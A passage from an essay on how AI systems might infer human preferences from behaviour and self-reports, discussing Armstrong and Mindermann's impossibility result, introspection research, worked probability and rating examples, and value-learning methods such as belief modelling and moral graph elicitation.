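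Researchers who train AI systems on people's judgements also need such assumptions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers typically ask people which of two outputs they prefer and fit a reward function to the answers. As Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, nobody can observe a person's reward function, so developers must assume a model of how people arrive at the preferences they express. If that model is poor, the system may learn the wrong reward function even from sincere answers.

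People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, though they rarely notice making them in everyday life. But the agreement is only partial. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values depend on the order of the questions. So we couldn't ask the man which of his actions were mistakes and treat his answer as final.

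### Looking inside

So far the observer has seen only behaviour. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists using information about the planner's internal structure as one way around the impossibility result. For people, that would mean looking inside the brain.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate how this could help with a poker player called Alice. She has a very strong hand, which loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, but instead of folding, Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

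Suppose we could read the program that Alice follows, and that it is one of two versions. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. We could then tell whether she wanted to win or lose, but only if the variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. We couldn't rely on such names in Alice's brain, because nobody has labelled its parts.

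Armstrong therefore distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent:

- With black-box access, we know how the agent would respond to any input, and so we know its policy.
- With white-box access, we also know the algorithm inside, including its modules and how they connect, but not what any module is for.
- With structured white-box access, we know what the modules do or mean, so we can correctly label one "beliefs" and another "preferences".

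Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, so observing behaviour alone doesn't reveal an algorithm's internal structure. For example, we could always add a part that does nothing. Armstrong thinks that preferring simple explanations works well for inferring that structure, but not for labelling its parts.

In his diagram of a simple agent, observations feed into a module for beliefs and a module for preferences, and both feed into a module that selects actions. We can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the diagram's shape. We can also stretch a label to cover more of the agent. If "action selector" covers almost the whole agent, the other two modules only pass information along, and the agent is much like the man with no preferences. If "preferences" covers almost everything, the agent resembles the maximiser or the minimiser. These stretched versions are simpler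 than a sensible division because nobody has to specify the boundaries between the modules.

Nichols and Stich could reply that a state counts as a desire because of its causal role, which would rule out most careless labelling. But someone has to describe that role in enough detail to exclude the alternatives. Armstrong suggests adding, for example, that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. This would help in many cases, but the man may believe all his life that sugar is sweet, while his desire for cake comes and goes within an hour. We could instead say that he has a constant desire to eat cake when he is hungry. As Armstrong (2020) observes in *Learning human preferences*, there is no clear distinction between a preference that depends on circumstances and a fixed preference about what to do in those circumstances.

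### Preferences that only onlookers calculate

In a comment on *Learning human preferences*, Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would solve the problem, and guessed that Armstrong would say no unless we also had a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

Armstrong answered with the three kinds of access, and Byrnes objected that this framing takes for granted that preferences are somewhere in the agent, waiting for a label. The agent might instead have internal quantities a, b, c and so on, with

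preferences = f(a, b, c, …),

where only onlookers ever calculate f. A person's body mass index is like this. It depends on their height and weight, but nothing in the body needs to work it out.

Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way people interpret robots and one another. Even a programmer who named every variable might not have chosen the most useful labels. Armstrong added that preferences could still turn out to be a natural way to describe an agent, once we put some effort into defining them. Another commenter thought the objection applied to everything, since any model is in some observer's head, and even the boundary of a black box is a matter of interpretation.

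That reply is fair in general, but Byrnes's suggestion has a consequence for self-report. If nothing in Anna's brain calculates f until someone asks what she wants, she would have to calculate something like f herself to answer her friend, as an onlooker would. This is close to what Carruthers thinks she does.

Some commenters expected an AI system to arrive at the same divisions as people because those divisions are useful. One pointed out that a program built from reusable parts is shorter than one that repeats the same code. Another gave the example of hockey teams switching ends for the second period. If you describe a team's aim separately from its tactics, you can explain the change in one sentence. Otherwise you have to describe every player's movements again. Similarly, knowing what people want helps to predict how they will change their plans when they learn something new.

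Armstrong replied that the best way to divide up an agent for a short description is unlikely to be the best way to separate its preferences from everything else. People's theory of mind makes certain divisions easy for them, and a system without one might not find the same divisions simple. But he allowed that such a system might find them simple too, and thought the question worth investigating empirically.

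The hockey example shows that some notion of a goal is useful for prediction, but a notion that works for prediction can be a bad guide to helping someone. To predict what the man will do at parties, we could say that he has a goal of eating cake whenever it is within reach. This would work very well, but we still would not know whether he would be grateful to us for putting cake within reach.

### Preferences as a stance

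In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong develops this difference between predicting people and helping them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent and work out what it would do given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. We might do this with a chess program to make its moves easier to predict. Armstrong describes a preference stance, which we take to find out what someone wants so that we can satisfy it. On this view, when we say that an agent has certain preferences, we are adopting an interpretation for a purpose, not stating a fact about the world.

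People take this stance towards one another by instinct, using what Armstrong calls an empathy machine. Its conclusions seem obvious because nearly everyone has a similar machine. People have also applied it to the weather and concluded that an angry Thor was throwing lightning. That explanation came easily, although a mind is far more complicated than electricity. Armstrong thinks that seeing a man as tempted by cake is likewise simple for us but complicated for a system without an empathy machine. Such a system could predict people perfectly and still describe them as fully rational, and in his view it would not be wrong.

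A reader called Veedrac objected that people really do have preferences. Veedrac would rather have a happy life than one of pure agony, and thinks anyone who denies this is factually mistaken. Preferences might be like temperature. We can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and simplicity gives us no reason to prefer either scale, but some things are still hotter than others. Veedrac concludes that Armstrong and Mindermann have shown only that the numbers in a reward function are arbitrary. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer wouldn't describe people as having any specific set of preferences, but that it was enough for people to have them in a subjective sense.

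The comparison with temperature supports Veedrac about agony. If one option makes the man scream, it would be perverse to leave open whether he is the tempted man or his mirror image. But we reject the perverse reading because we assume that how something feels to a person matters to what they want, and behaviour alone doesn't establish that assumption. So Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that observers need some normative assumption, but not that all such assumptions are equally good. Armstrong himself says the result doesn't mean that nobody can know anything. The comparison with temperature is less useful for the cake, which the man both enjoys and regrets.

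### How many assumptions would be enough?

If observers can't avoid normative assumptions, it matters a great deal how many they need. Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario and a pessimistic one.

In the optimistic scenario, developers label a few examples, D. They might specify that people are at least weakly rational, and that the effect of an irrelevant number on a price is a bias. The system generalises from these to rough categories of preference, belief and bias. It can then use a much larger body of material, D′, including psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. Without D, the system could treat this material only as more behaviour, like the man's remark about sugar. Now it can read a novel about a repentant drinker as information about what people like him want, and can recognise lies and exaggerations.

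In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that a few examples can't separate them. *Three anchorings* describes three situations in which a single detail (a number, an attitude or a taste) changes the price people put on chocolates. The change is clearly a bias in the first situation, debatable in the second, and clearly a preference in the third. If biases can shade into preferences like this, a system might sort every labelled example correctly and still make large mistakes on a new kind of case. Developers could correct those mistakes with more labels, but the system would go wrong again on cases slightly further from the labelled ones.

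Reading more wouldn't necessarily help. Armstrong's example is a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader considers who Herodotus was, what he had lived through and whether he was exaggerating, rather than taking the remark as an exact ranking. This already requires an understanding of preferences and beliefs. Greater intelligence wouldn't remove this difficulty, just as it wouldn't enable a system to classify pictures correctly if its trainers had mislabelled them.

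People manage to interpret one another, so a system might use their method. *Humans interpreting humans* proposes the normative assumption that one person's model of another is informative about what the other wants. Armstrong imagines a part of the mind, the Human Agency Interpreter, that produces these models. If a few examples were enough to locate it, the system could use it to work out the rest. But it may be just as entangled with the rest of the mind, in which case we would already need a theory of mind to find it.

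A separate component for reporting desires would bring us closer to the optimistic scenario. Suppose researchers found a part of the man's brain that passed the tests of specificity, dissociation and non-interference. They could trace its input back to the states it reads, which would be good candidates for the label "desires". If they could also change one of those states, as Tang and colleagues did with artificial neurons, they could check whether his reports and his efforts changed to match. Swapped labels would then be hard to defend, because changing his belief that there is cake in the kitchen should affect where he looks for it, but not whether he says he wants some.

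The researchers would still need normative assumptions, though perhaps only a few. They would have to assume that "I want" expresses wanting, and that the component reports what he wants and not its opposite. If he accurately reported that he wants the cake and also wants to eat less sugar, they would have to decide which desire an assistant should serve.

Without such a component, our position would depend on what produces the reports instead. If Carruthers is right, the Human Agency Interpreter is the mindreading faculty, and it also produces the man's account of himself. Researchers who isolated it would have something like Byrnes's function f, in the form people actually use. That would also be close to the optimistic scenario, but a system that relied on it would make the same mistakes it does, such as P.S.'s explanation of the shovel.

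If the man uses the transparency method, his sentence expresses a judgement that eating less sugar would be desirable, and he reaches it by the same reasoning he uses for everything else. A system could learn a good deal about his judgements from his reports, but it would need a further assumption to infer his desires from them. The pessimistic scenario is most likely if his wants, his attention and his picture of himself keep changing one another. A system might then learn very little from his remarks about sugar over lunch about what he wants when someone brings in a cake.

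## How should self-reports be used in modelling human values?

In 2011 the writer Luke Muehlhauser argued that introspection is too poor a guide to our desires to build a good future on. Muehlhauser cited choice blindness, split-brain patients and children who lost interest in drawing after being promised a reward for it. Rebuilding the world to match what people say about their motives, Muehlhauser thought, would probably not give them what they really want. Inferring desires from behaviour alone probably wouldn't work either, so a less naive approach would study the algorithms the brain uses to motivate action.

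Readers objected that a brain scan should not count for more than a person's own words and actions in defining what that person really wants. One imagined volunteers living in surroundings planned from their scans. If we distrust both what people say and what they do, we can't find out whether the volunteers like it there by asking them or by seeing whether they stay. The reader could think only of crude measures, such as a rise in depression or suicide.

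A third reader asked us to suppose that aliens had tampered with our brains so that many of our seemingly random actions were subtly aimed at invading Moldova. We still wouldn't find the invasion appealing when we imagined it. The reader suggested that, in an important sense, we don't care about invading Moldova, whatever a brain scan shows. Someone else agreed but defended Muehlhauser's conclusion because people's descriptions of what they want are very incomplete, and nobody listing their wishes would think to mention Moldova.

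None of this shows that reports are accurate. But a scan needs interpreting just as behaviour does, and whether the person disowns a drive seems relevant to the interpretation. Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* describes an imaginary agent for which the choice is especially awkward. An unconscious part of the agent wants health, sex, status and power. A conscious part decides what the agent says and does, but the unconscious part can reward it with pleasure, punish it with pain and change its goals. The agent might become obsessed with number theory because mathematicians have status, then suddenly decide that politics matters more. It sincerely says it loves mathematics for its own sake, because the conscious part doesn't know what the unconscious part is doing.

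Dai asks whose preferences an AI system should extract. The agent as a whole seems to want status and power, with the love of mathematics only a means to them. If we count only the conscious part, what it wants depends on the day we ask. Dai also considers a compromise between the two, but isn't sure what would justify it. A perfect faculty of introspection wouldn't help, because it would only report the conscious part's current goals more reliably.

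So self-reports alone can't determine what an assistant should serve. They can still be evidence, and how strong that evidence is depends on where the reports come from.

### What a report adds to an act

Suppose an assistant is trying to work out whether Anna wants a job abroad, and starts at even odds. It learns that she spent an evening looking at flats in the city where the job is. Later she says that she wants the job.

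An invented example can show how much each piece of evidence is worth. Suppose 2,000 people have the same job offer, and half of them want the job. Of those who want it, 70% look at flats and 90% say yes when asked if they want it. Of those who don't, 30% look at flats and 10% say yes.

First, suppose the act and the report are independent. This means that among people who want the job, those who have looked at flats are no more likely than the rest to say yes, and that the same is true among people who don't want it. We can then multiply the odds:

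1 × (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 21.

Odds of 21 to 1 are a probability of 21/22, or about 0.95.

Now suppose that half of all reports restate what people infer from their own behaviour. Anna thinks, "I've been looking at flats, so I must want to go." Everyone in this half who looked at flats says yes, whether or not they want the job. The other half report as before. Among people who looked at flats, someone who wants the job therefore says yes with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and someone who doesn't says yes with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. A yes now multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, instead of 9. The final odds are about 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

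| | Want the job | Don't want it | Share who want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Looked at flats | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Looked and said yes, reports independent | 630 | 30 | 95% |
| Looked and said yes, half of reports restate the act | 665 | 165 | 80% |

If an assistant wrongly assumed independence, it would estimate its error rate at one person in 22, when the actual rate would be one in five. The difference matters when the assistant is about to act on its estimate, for example by paying a deposit on a flat.

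People who looked at flats and merely restate that act never say no, so every "no" comes from someone who isn't restating it. About 21% of those who looked at flats and said no want the job, whether or not half of reports are restatements. Reports that contradict what a person has done therefore keep their full value as evidence, while reports that agree with it may be worth much less than they seem.

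If Anna knows her desires through a monitoring mechanism, her report is plausibly independent of her behaviour, because the mechanism doesn't use behaviour as evidence. If Carruthers is right, its independence depends on how much she relies on private evidence, such as her inner speech and her feelings about the city. Morris and colleagues found that people described their own choices better than observers did, which suggests that, at least for homes and films, reports do more than restate behaviour. If Anna uses the transparency method, a recruiter who talked up the job could undermine independence by leading her both to look at flats and to say she wants to go, even if she doesn't much want to.

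### Treating reports as readings

The simplest option is to treat self-reports like readings from an imperfect instrument and calibrate them against another measure of what people want. This assumes that the desire exists before anyone asks about it, that the report depends on the desire, and that the errors follow a stable pattern.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people in the United States choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants then made 13 new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 71% of these from a person's instructions, 74% from their earlier choices, and 65% with no information about the person. Two well-chosen earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

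When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, the match rose to 73%, so the written format was not itself the problem. People could see their own choices while they wrote, yet Claude described their tastes more usefully from the same record. The gap may reflect poor expression rather than poor introspection, since people's instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's averaged 1,546. GPT-5.4's descriptions were no more useful than people's own, so the advantage also depended on which model wrote the description.

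Choices worked better than instructions for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and there was no difference for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked participants which of the two the agent should use, participants did little better than chance at picking the one that suited them. An assistant therefore can't find out whether to trust someone's instructions just by asking. Developers' decisions may matter too. When the agent had both sources and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

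Calibrating self-reports also requires a measure to compare them with, and the choice of measure can change the result. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities of AI responses were to them, then rated 29,347 responses. The researchers first measured the qualities by features of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for "factual and informative". On this measure, people's stated priorities barely predicted what they rewarded. When the researchers instead measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the response, people who gave a quality higher priority did tend to reward it more.

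The survey had never asked about length, yet of all the text features, length had the strongest association with ratings. People who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave less weight to length in others, but their priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict that weight. An assistant might therefore learn more from "that was too long" than from a settings page on which someone ranks helpfulness above creativity. But adding personal information improved predictions of which response someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better general model. Most people had rated only a handful of conversations, so their individual tastes were hard to estimate.

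People can also misjudge how many features they consider. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants who based their decisions on very few features still reported that relatively more features were relevant. Such an error could be corrected if it were consistent across situations.

The method fails if the error in a person's reports changes with the situation. A correction estimated from Anna's answers to a stranger may be wrong for her answers to her employer, and Byrnes's two ways of asking about the move would each need a separate correction. Using choices as the standard carries a less obvious danger. The man who eats cake and says he wants less sugar would appear to be misreporting what he wants, and the assistant would replace his wish for less sugar with a wish for cake.

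### Comparing approval with action

A system could use the difference between a person's words and behaviour instead of choosing between them. A reader of Armstrong's work on normative assumptions suggested treating approval and action as two channels. Both come from the same preferences and beliefs, but each has its own biases. For example, people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, and racial bias may affect what someone does but not what they approve of. A system could therefore learn one model from people's actions and another from their approval, and attribute the differences to bias.

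Developers already collect many kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) compares six, including ratings, demonstrations, corrections and descriptions of what is good or bad about certain features. The researchers generated this feedback from an expert model, though, so the comparison can't show how people's biases differ between types of feedback.

A little algebra shows what the comparison can and can't reveal. Let w be how much the man really values sweetness, and let b<sub>act</sub> and b<sub>app</sub> be the biases in his actions and his approval. Then

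- weight in his actions = w + b<sub>act</sub>
- weight in his approval = w + b<sub>app</sub>
- difference = b<sub>act</sub> − b<sub>app</sub>

Suppose the weight on sweetness is 0.6 when inferred from his actions and 0.2 when inferred from his approval, a difference of 0.4. If approval is unbiased, w is 0.2 and temptation adds 0.4 to the weight inferred from his actions. If action is unbiased, w is 0.6 and he understates how much he likes cake because he wants to be disciplined. The data fit both readings equally well. A bias that affects both channels equally doesn't show up in the difference at all.

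So the comparison shows where something may be wrong, but an observer still needs a normative assumption to decide which channel to believe, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect. The reader who proposed the method accepted this and hoped only to need fewer assumptions. That hope is reasonable if the biases in approval are small or already familiar. A comment on *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* points out one such bias, the wish to protect one's self-image, which can lead people to say foolish things about remote situations.

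*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes interpreting people's mistakes as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. This assumption could help to choose between the readings, because an observer would then give more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. It would favour the man's approval if he grabbed the cake while talking to someone but had considered his diet for weeks. It wouldn't if he had thought about neither, or if he had carefully chosen the cake and then talked about sugar to be polite.

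The method's assumption about introspection is that approval draws on the same preferences as action but goes wrong in different ways. If people decide what they approve of by interpreting what they have done, approval and action will agree too often, and the system will mistake a shared error for a preference. If approval expresses only what people think they ought to want, the two will differ for reasons that have little to do with bias in action. The system might then help the man live by a standard he repeats but doesn't care about.

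### Modelling what the reporter believes

A person's judgement can be sound but rest on a false belief about what happened. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, when it was only in front of it. A system that took this approval literally would learn that people want the hand to be in front of the ball.

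Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attributing the feedback to what the evaluator believed the robot had done. They represent an event by its features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. If R<sub>i</sub> is how much the person likes feature i, and e<sub>i</sub> is how strongly they believe the feature is present, then

rating = e<sub>1</sub>R<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub>R<sub>2</sub> + … + e<sub>n</sub>R<sub>n</sub>.

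A system given the ratings and the beliefs can try to solve for the likings, then apply them to the features that are actually present.

In one of their examples, a child rates four stories. The table gives the strength of each feature as the child sees it. The last column, which we explain below, is not in the original example.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating | Rating to please a parent |
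|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The four ratings are enough to work out the child's four likings. Let n be the child's liking for non-linear plots and m for moral lessons. Story 2 gives n + m = 1 and story 4 gives 3n + 2m = 4, so n = 2 and m = −1. The other two stories then give a liking of −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness.

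Ratings aren't enough to work out what a person values if the person never notices one of the features. In another example, an evaluator rates computer code without spotting a security flaw. Nobody can tell from those ratings whether the evaluator hates security flaws, loves them or doesn't care about them. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator does see a flaw solves the problem. The method can therefore work despite some mistaken beliefs, as long as the system knows what they are and has the right examples. Since nobody can write down everything an evaluator believes, Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of large AI models could stand in for the evaluator's own concepts.

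They also mention that people may lack full access to R, the object that records a person's likings. For most of the theory they set this aside and assume that the person can compute how good something seems. People find it easier to choose between two options than to produce a number, but relying on their choices still assumes that those choices reflect R.

The last column of the table shows what can happen if it doesn't. Suppose the child thinks a parent would like them to enjoy moral lessons, and adds 2 points to a story's rating for each unit of moral lesson. Stories 2 and 4 now give n + m = 3 and 3n + 2m = 8, so n is still 2 but m is 1. The system concludes that the child enjoys moral lessons. Its model of what the child believes about the stories is perfect, and the new ratings fit the equations exactly, so the error can't be detected from the data.

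To detect the child's wish to please the parent, the system would have to model the child's beliefs about the parent as well. More stories of the same kind wouldn't help, because the wish to please and a real liking for moral lessons have the same effect on every rating. Private ratings might separate the two, just as Anna might answer differently without her employer in the room, but only if the child isn't also trying to live up to a self-image when alone.

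### Reports that help to make a value

The methods so far all look for something that exists before the report. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are basic in this way. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that rationality means satisfying them as fully as possible, and which aims to make AI systems act on them. This approach is common. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers on value alignment, 82% of which treated preferences as a stand-in for values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this practice to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what agents value from what they do.

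On this criticism, a preference contains too little information to represent a value. If we know only that Anna prefers taking the job to staying, we don't know why, so we can't predict what she would think of a similar job nearer her father. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. Anna evaluates the options by several standards, such as adventure, financial security and loyalty to her family. She then tries to weigh these against one another, and finally decides what to do. Weighing them can fail to produce an answer. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom may find neither option better, but wouldn't call them equally good.

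If Anna hasn't yet weighed adventure against loyalty, a system that asks "Do you want the job?" is prompting her to weigh them. Her considered answer may help make it true that she values one more than the other, as Moran and Taylor would expect. A designer who accepts this has less reason to worry about whether she detected a desire accurately, and more reason to ask whether she reflected under good conditions, with the relevant facts, enough time and the freedom to say no.

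Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of trying to satisfy preferences, and that everyone affected should agree on those standards. This seems right, since a good assistant wouldn't exploit someone's craving just because the craving predicts their behaviour. But the assistant would still need to know whether Anna wanted help with her visa, so it would still have to interpret what she says.

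Several researchers have tried to learn values by asking people for their reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes a nonsense sentence about having a "flurk" in their "glooben". An annotator preferred the longer of two polite replies. They said the shorter reply sounded dismissive, but someone who saw only the choice would naturally guess that they liked the extra detail, which is a quite different principle.

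Bell and colleagues therefore use a language model to turn people's reasons into principles, group similar ones, and keep those that best predict people's preferences. They add principles from general statements of what people want from AI, because serious harm doesn't come up when someone compares two harmless replies. In a survey, 41 of 51 people preferred the resulting set of ten principles to a set inferred from preferences alone. We can't tell how much of this result was due to people's reasons, because half of the ten principles came from the general statements, and many participants praised the set for its concern with safety, ethics and fairness. When other participants rated the principles one at a time, they showed no clear preference for either set.

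Bell and colleagues describe the annotators' explanations as their actual reasons, but Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers should make us cautious about that. Chen and colleagues likewise found that people's reasons for choosing a response reflected the qualities they perceived in it more than measured features such as its length. An annotator might have liked a reply because it was long, but sincerely said they liked its tone. Even if the explanation is wrong about the cause, it may express a standard that the annotator endorses. Someone who learns that length swayed them could still say that assistants shouldn't be dismissive. People's stated reasons can therefore help us decide how a system ought to behave even when they don't reliably explain why people chose a response.

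*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that modelling values takes more structure than preferences or free text provide. Preferences don't distinguish a person who puts career before relationships out of ambition from one who does so under social pressure. In free text, people may contribute slogans, or accept a value that the AI system suggested and later appear to have stated it themselves. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold. Edelman and colleagues admit that the work is still mostly theoretical.

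Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues introduced in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It tries to find out what they would pay attention to when choosing what to say to her, such as whether their words were kind or supportive. Asking for a preference instead would tend to produce a divisive verdict, and asking for a statement might produce "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The results form a graph in which each link records that one value is wiser than another in a given context.

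Calling one value "wiser" than another requires a standard. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value might improve on an old one by correcting an error or omission in it, or by explaining how to balance two conflicting values. Respect for a listener, for instance, could explain when tact should come before honesty. This standard would help distinguish a change that someone endorses on reflection from one produced by advertising or pressure. If Anna's wish for adventure gives way after she remembers how much her father's company matters to her, the change is an improvement by her own standards, but it may not be if her wish gives way because the assistant keeps mentioning him.

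Treating considered reports as partly creating a person's values assumes much less about introspection than the other methods do, because it doesn't need a component that reads a stored desire. It does assume that the person's reflection responds to things they care about and that its result influences them afterwards. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for preferring faces they had rejected, so fluent reasons in an interview don't show that either assumption is true. The man with the cake might reflect carefully, settle on a value of moderation, and find that it has no influence on him at the next party. If so, an assistant that served only that value would have the wrong model of him.

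The method can also do harm when the person already has a desire to report. If Anna has quietly wanted the job for years, a long conversation about family duty might produce a new answer that displaces that desire, and the assistant would record the result as an improvement. The assistant's influence would be especially hard to notice because Anna would agree with the new answer.

A reader of *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* made a suggestion that partly helps designers tell good reflection from skilful steering. The reader proposed that a system should work out every reasonable interpretation of what a person wants, construct cases on which these interpretations disagree, and ask the person about those cases. The author replied that people can't reliably tell an AI system what they value through text, even with prompting, and that they often contradict themselves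 because they haven't thought for long enough. Such questions would at least show where the contradictions are.

Designers could also interview people about the same decision several times, weeks apart, varying the order of the considerations and using interviewers who lean in different directions. If Anna kept reaching a similar view, and later made choices that fit it and didn't regret them, the interviews would have found or formed a preference that an assistant could reasonably act on. If her view shifted to match whatever the latest interviewer favoured, the assistant would do better to keep both options open for her, perhaps by asking the employer for more time.
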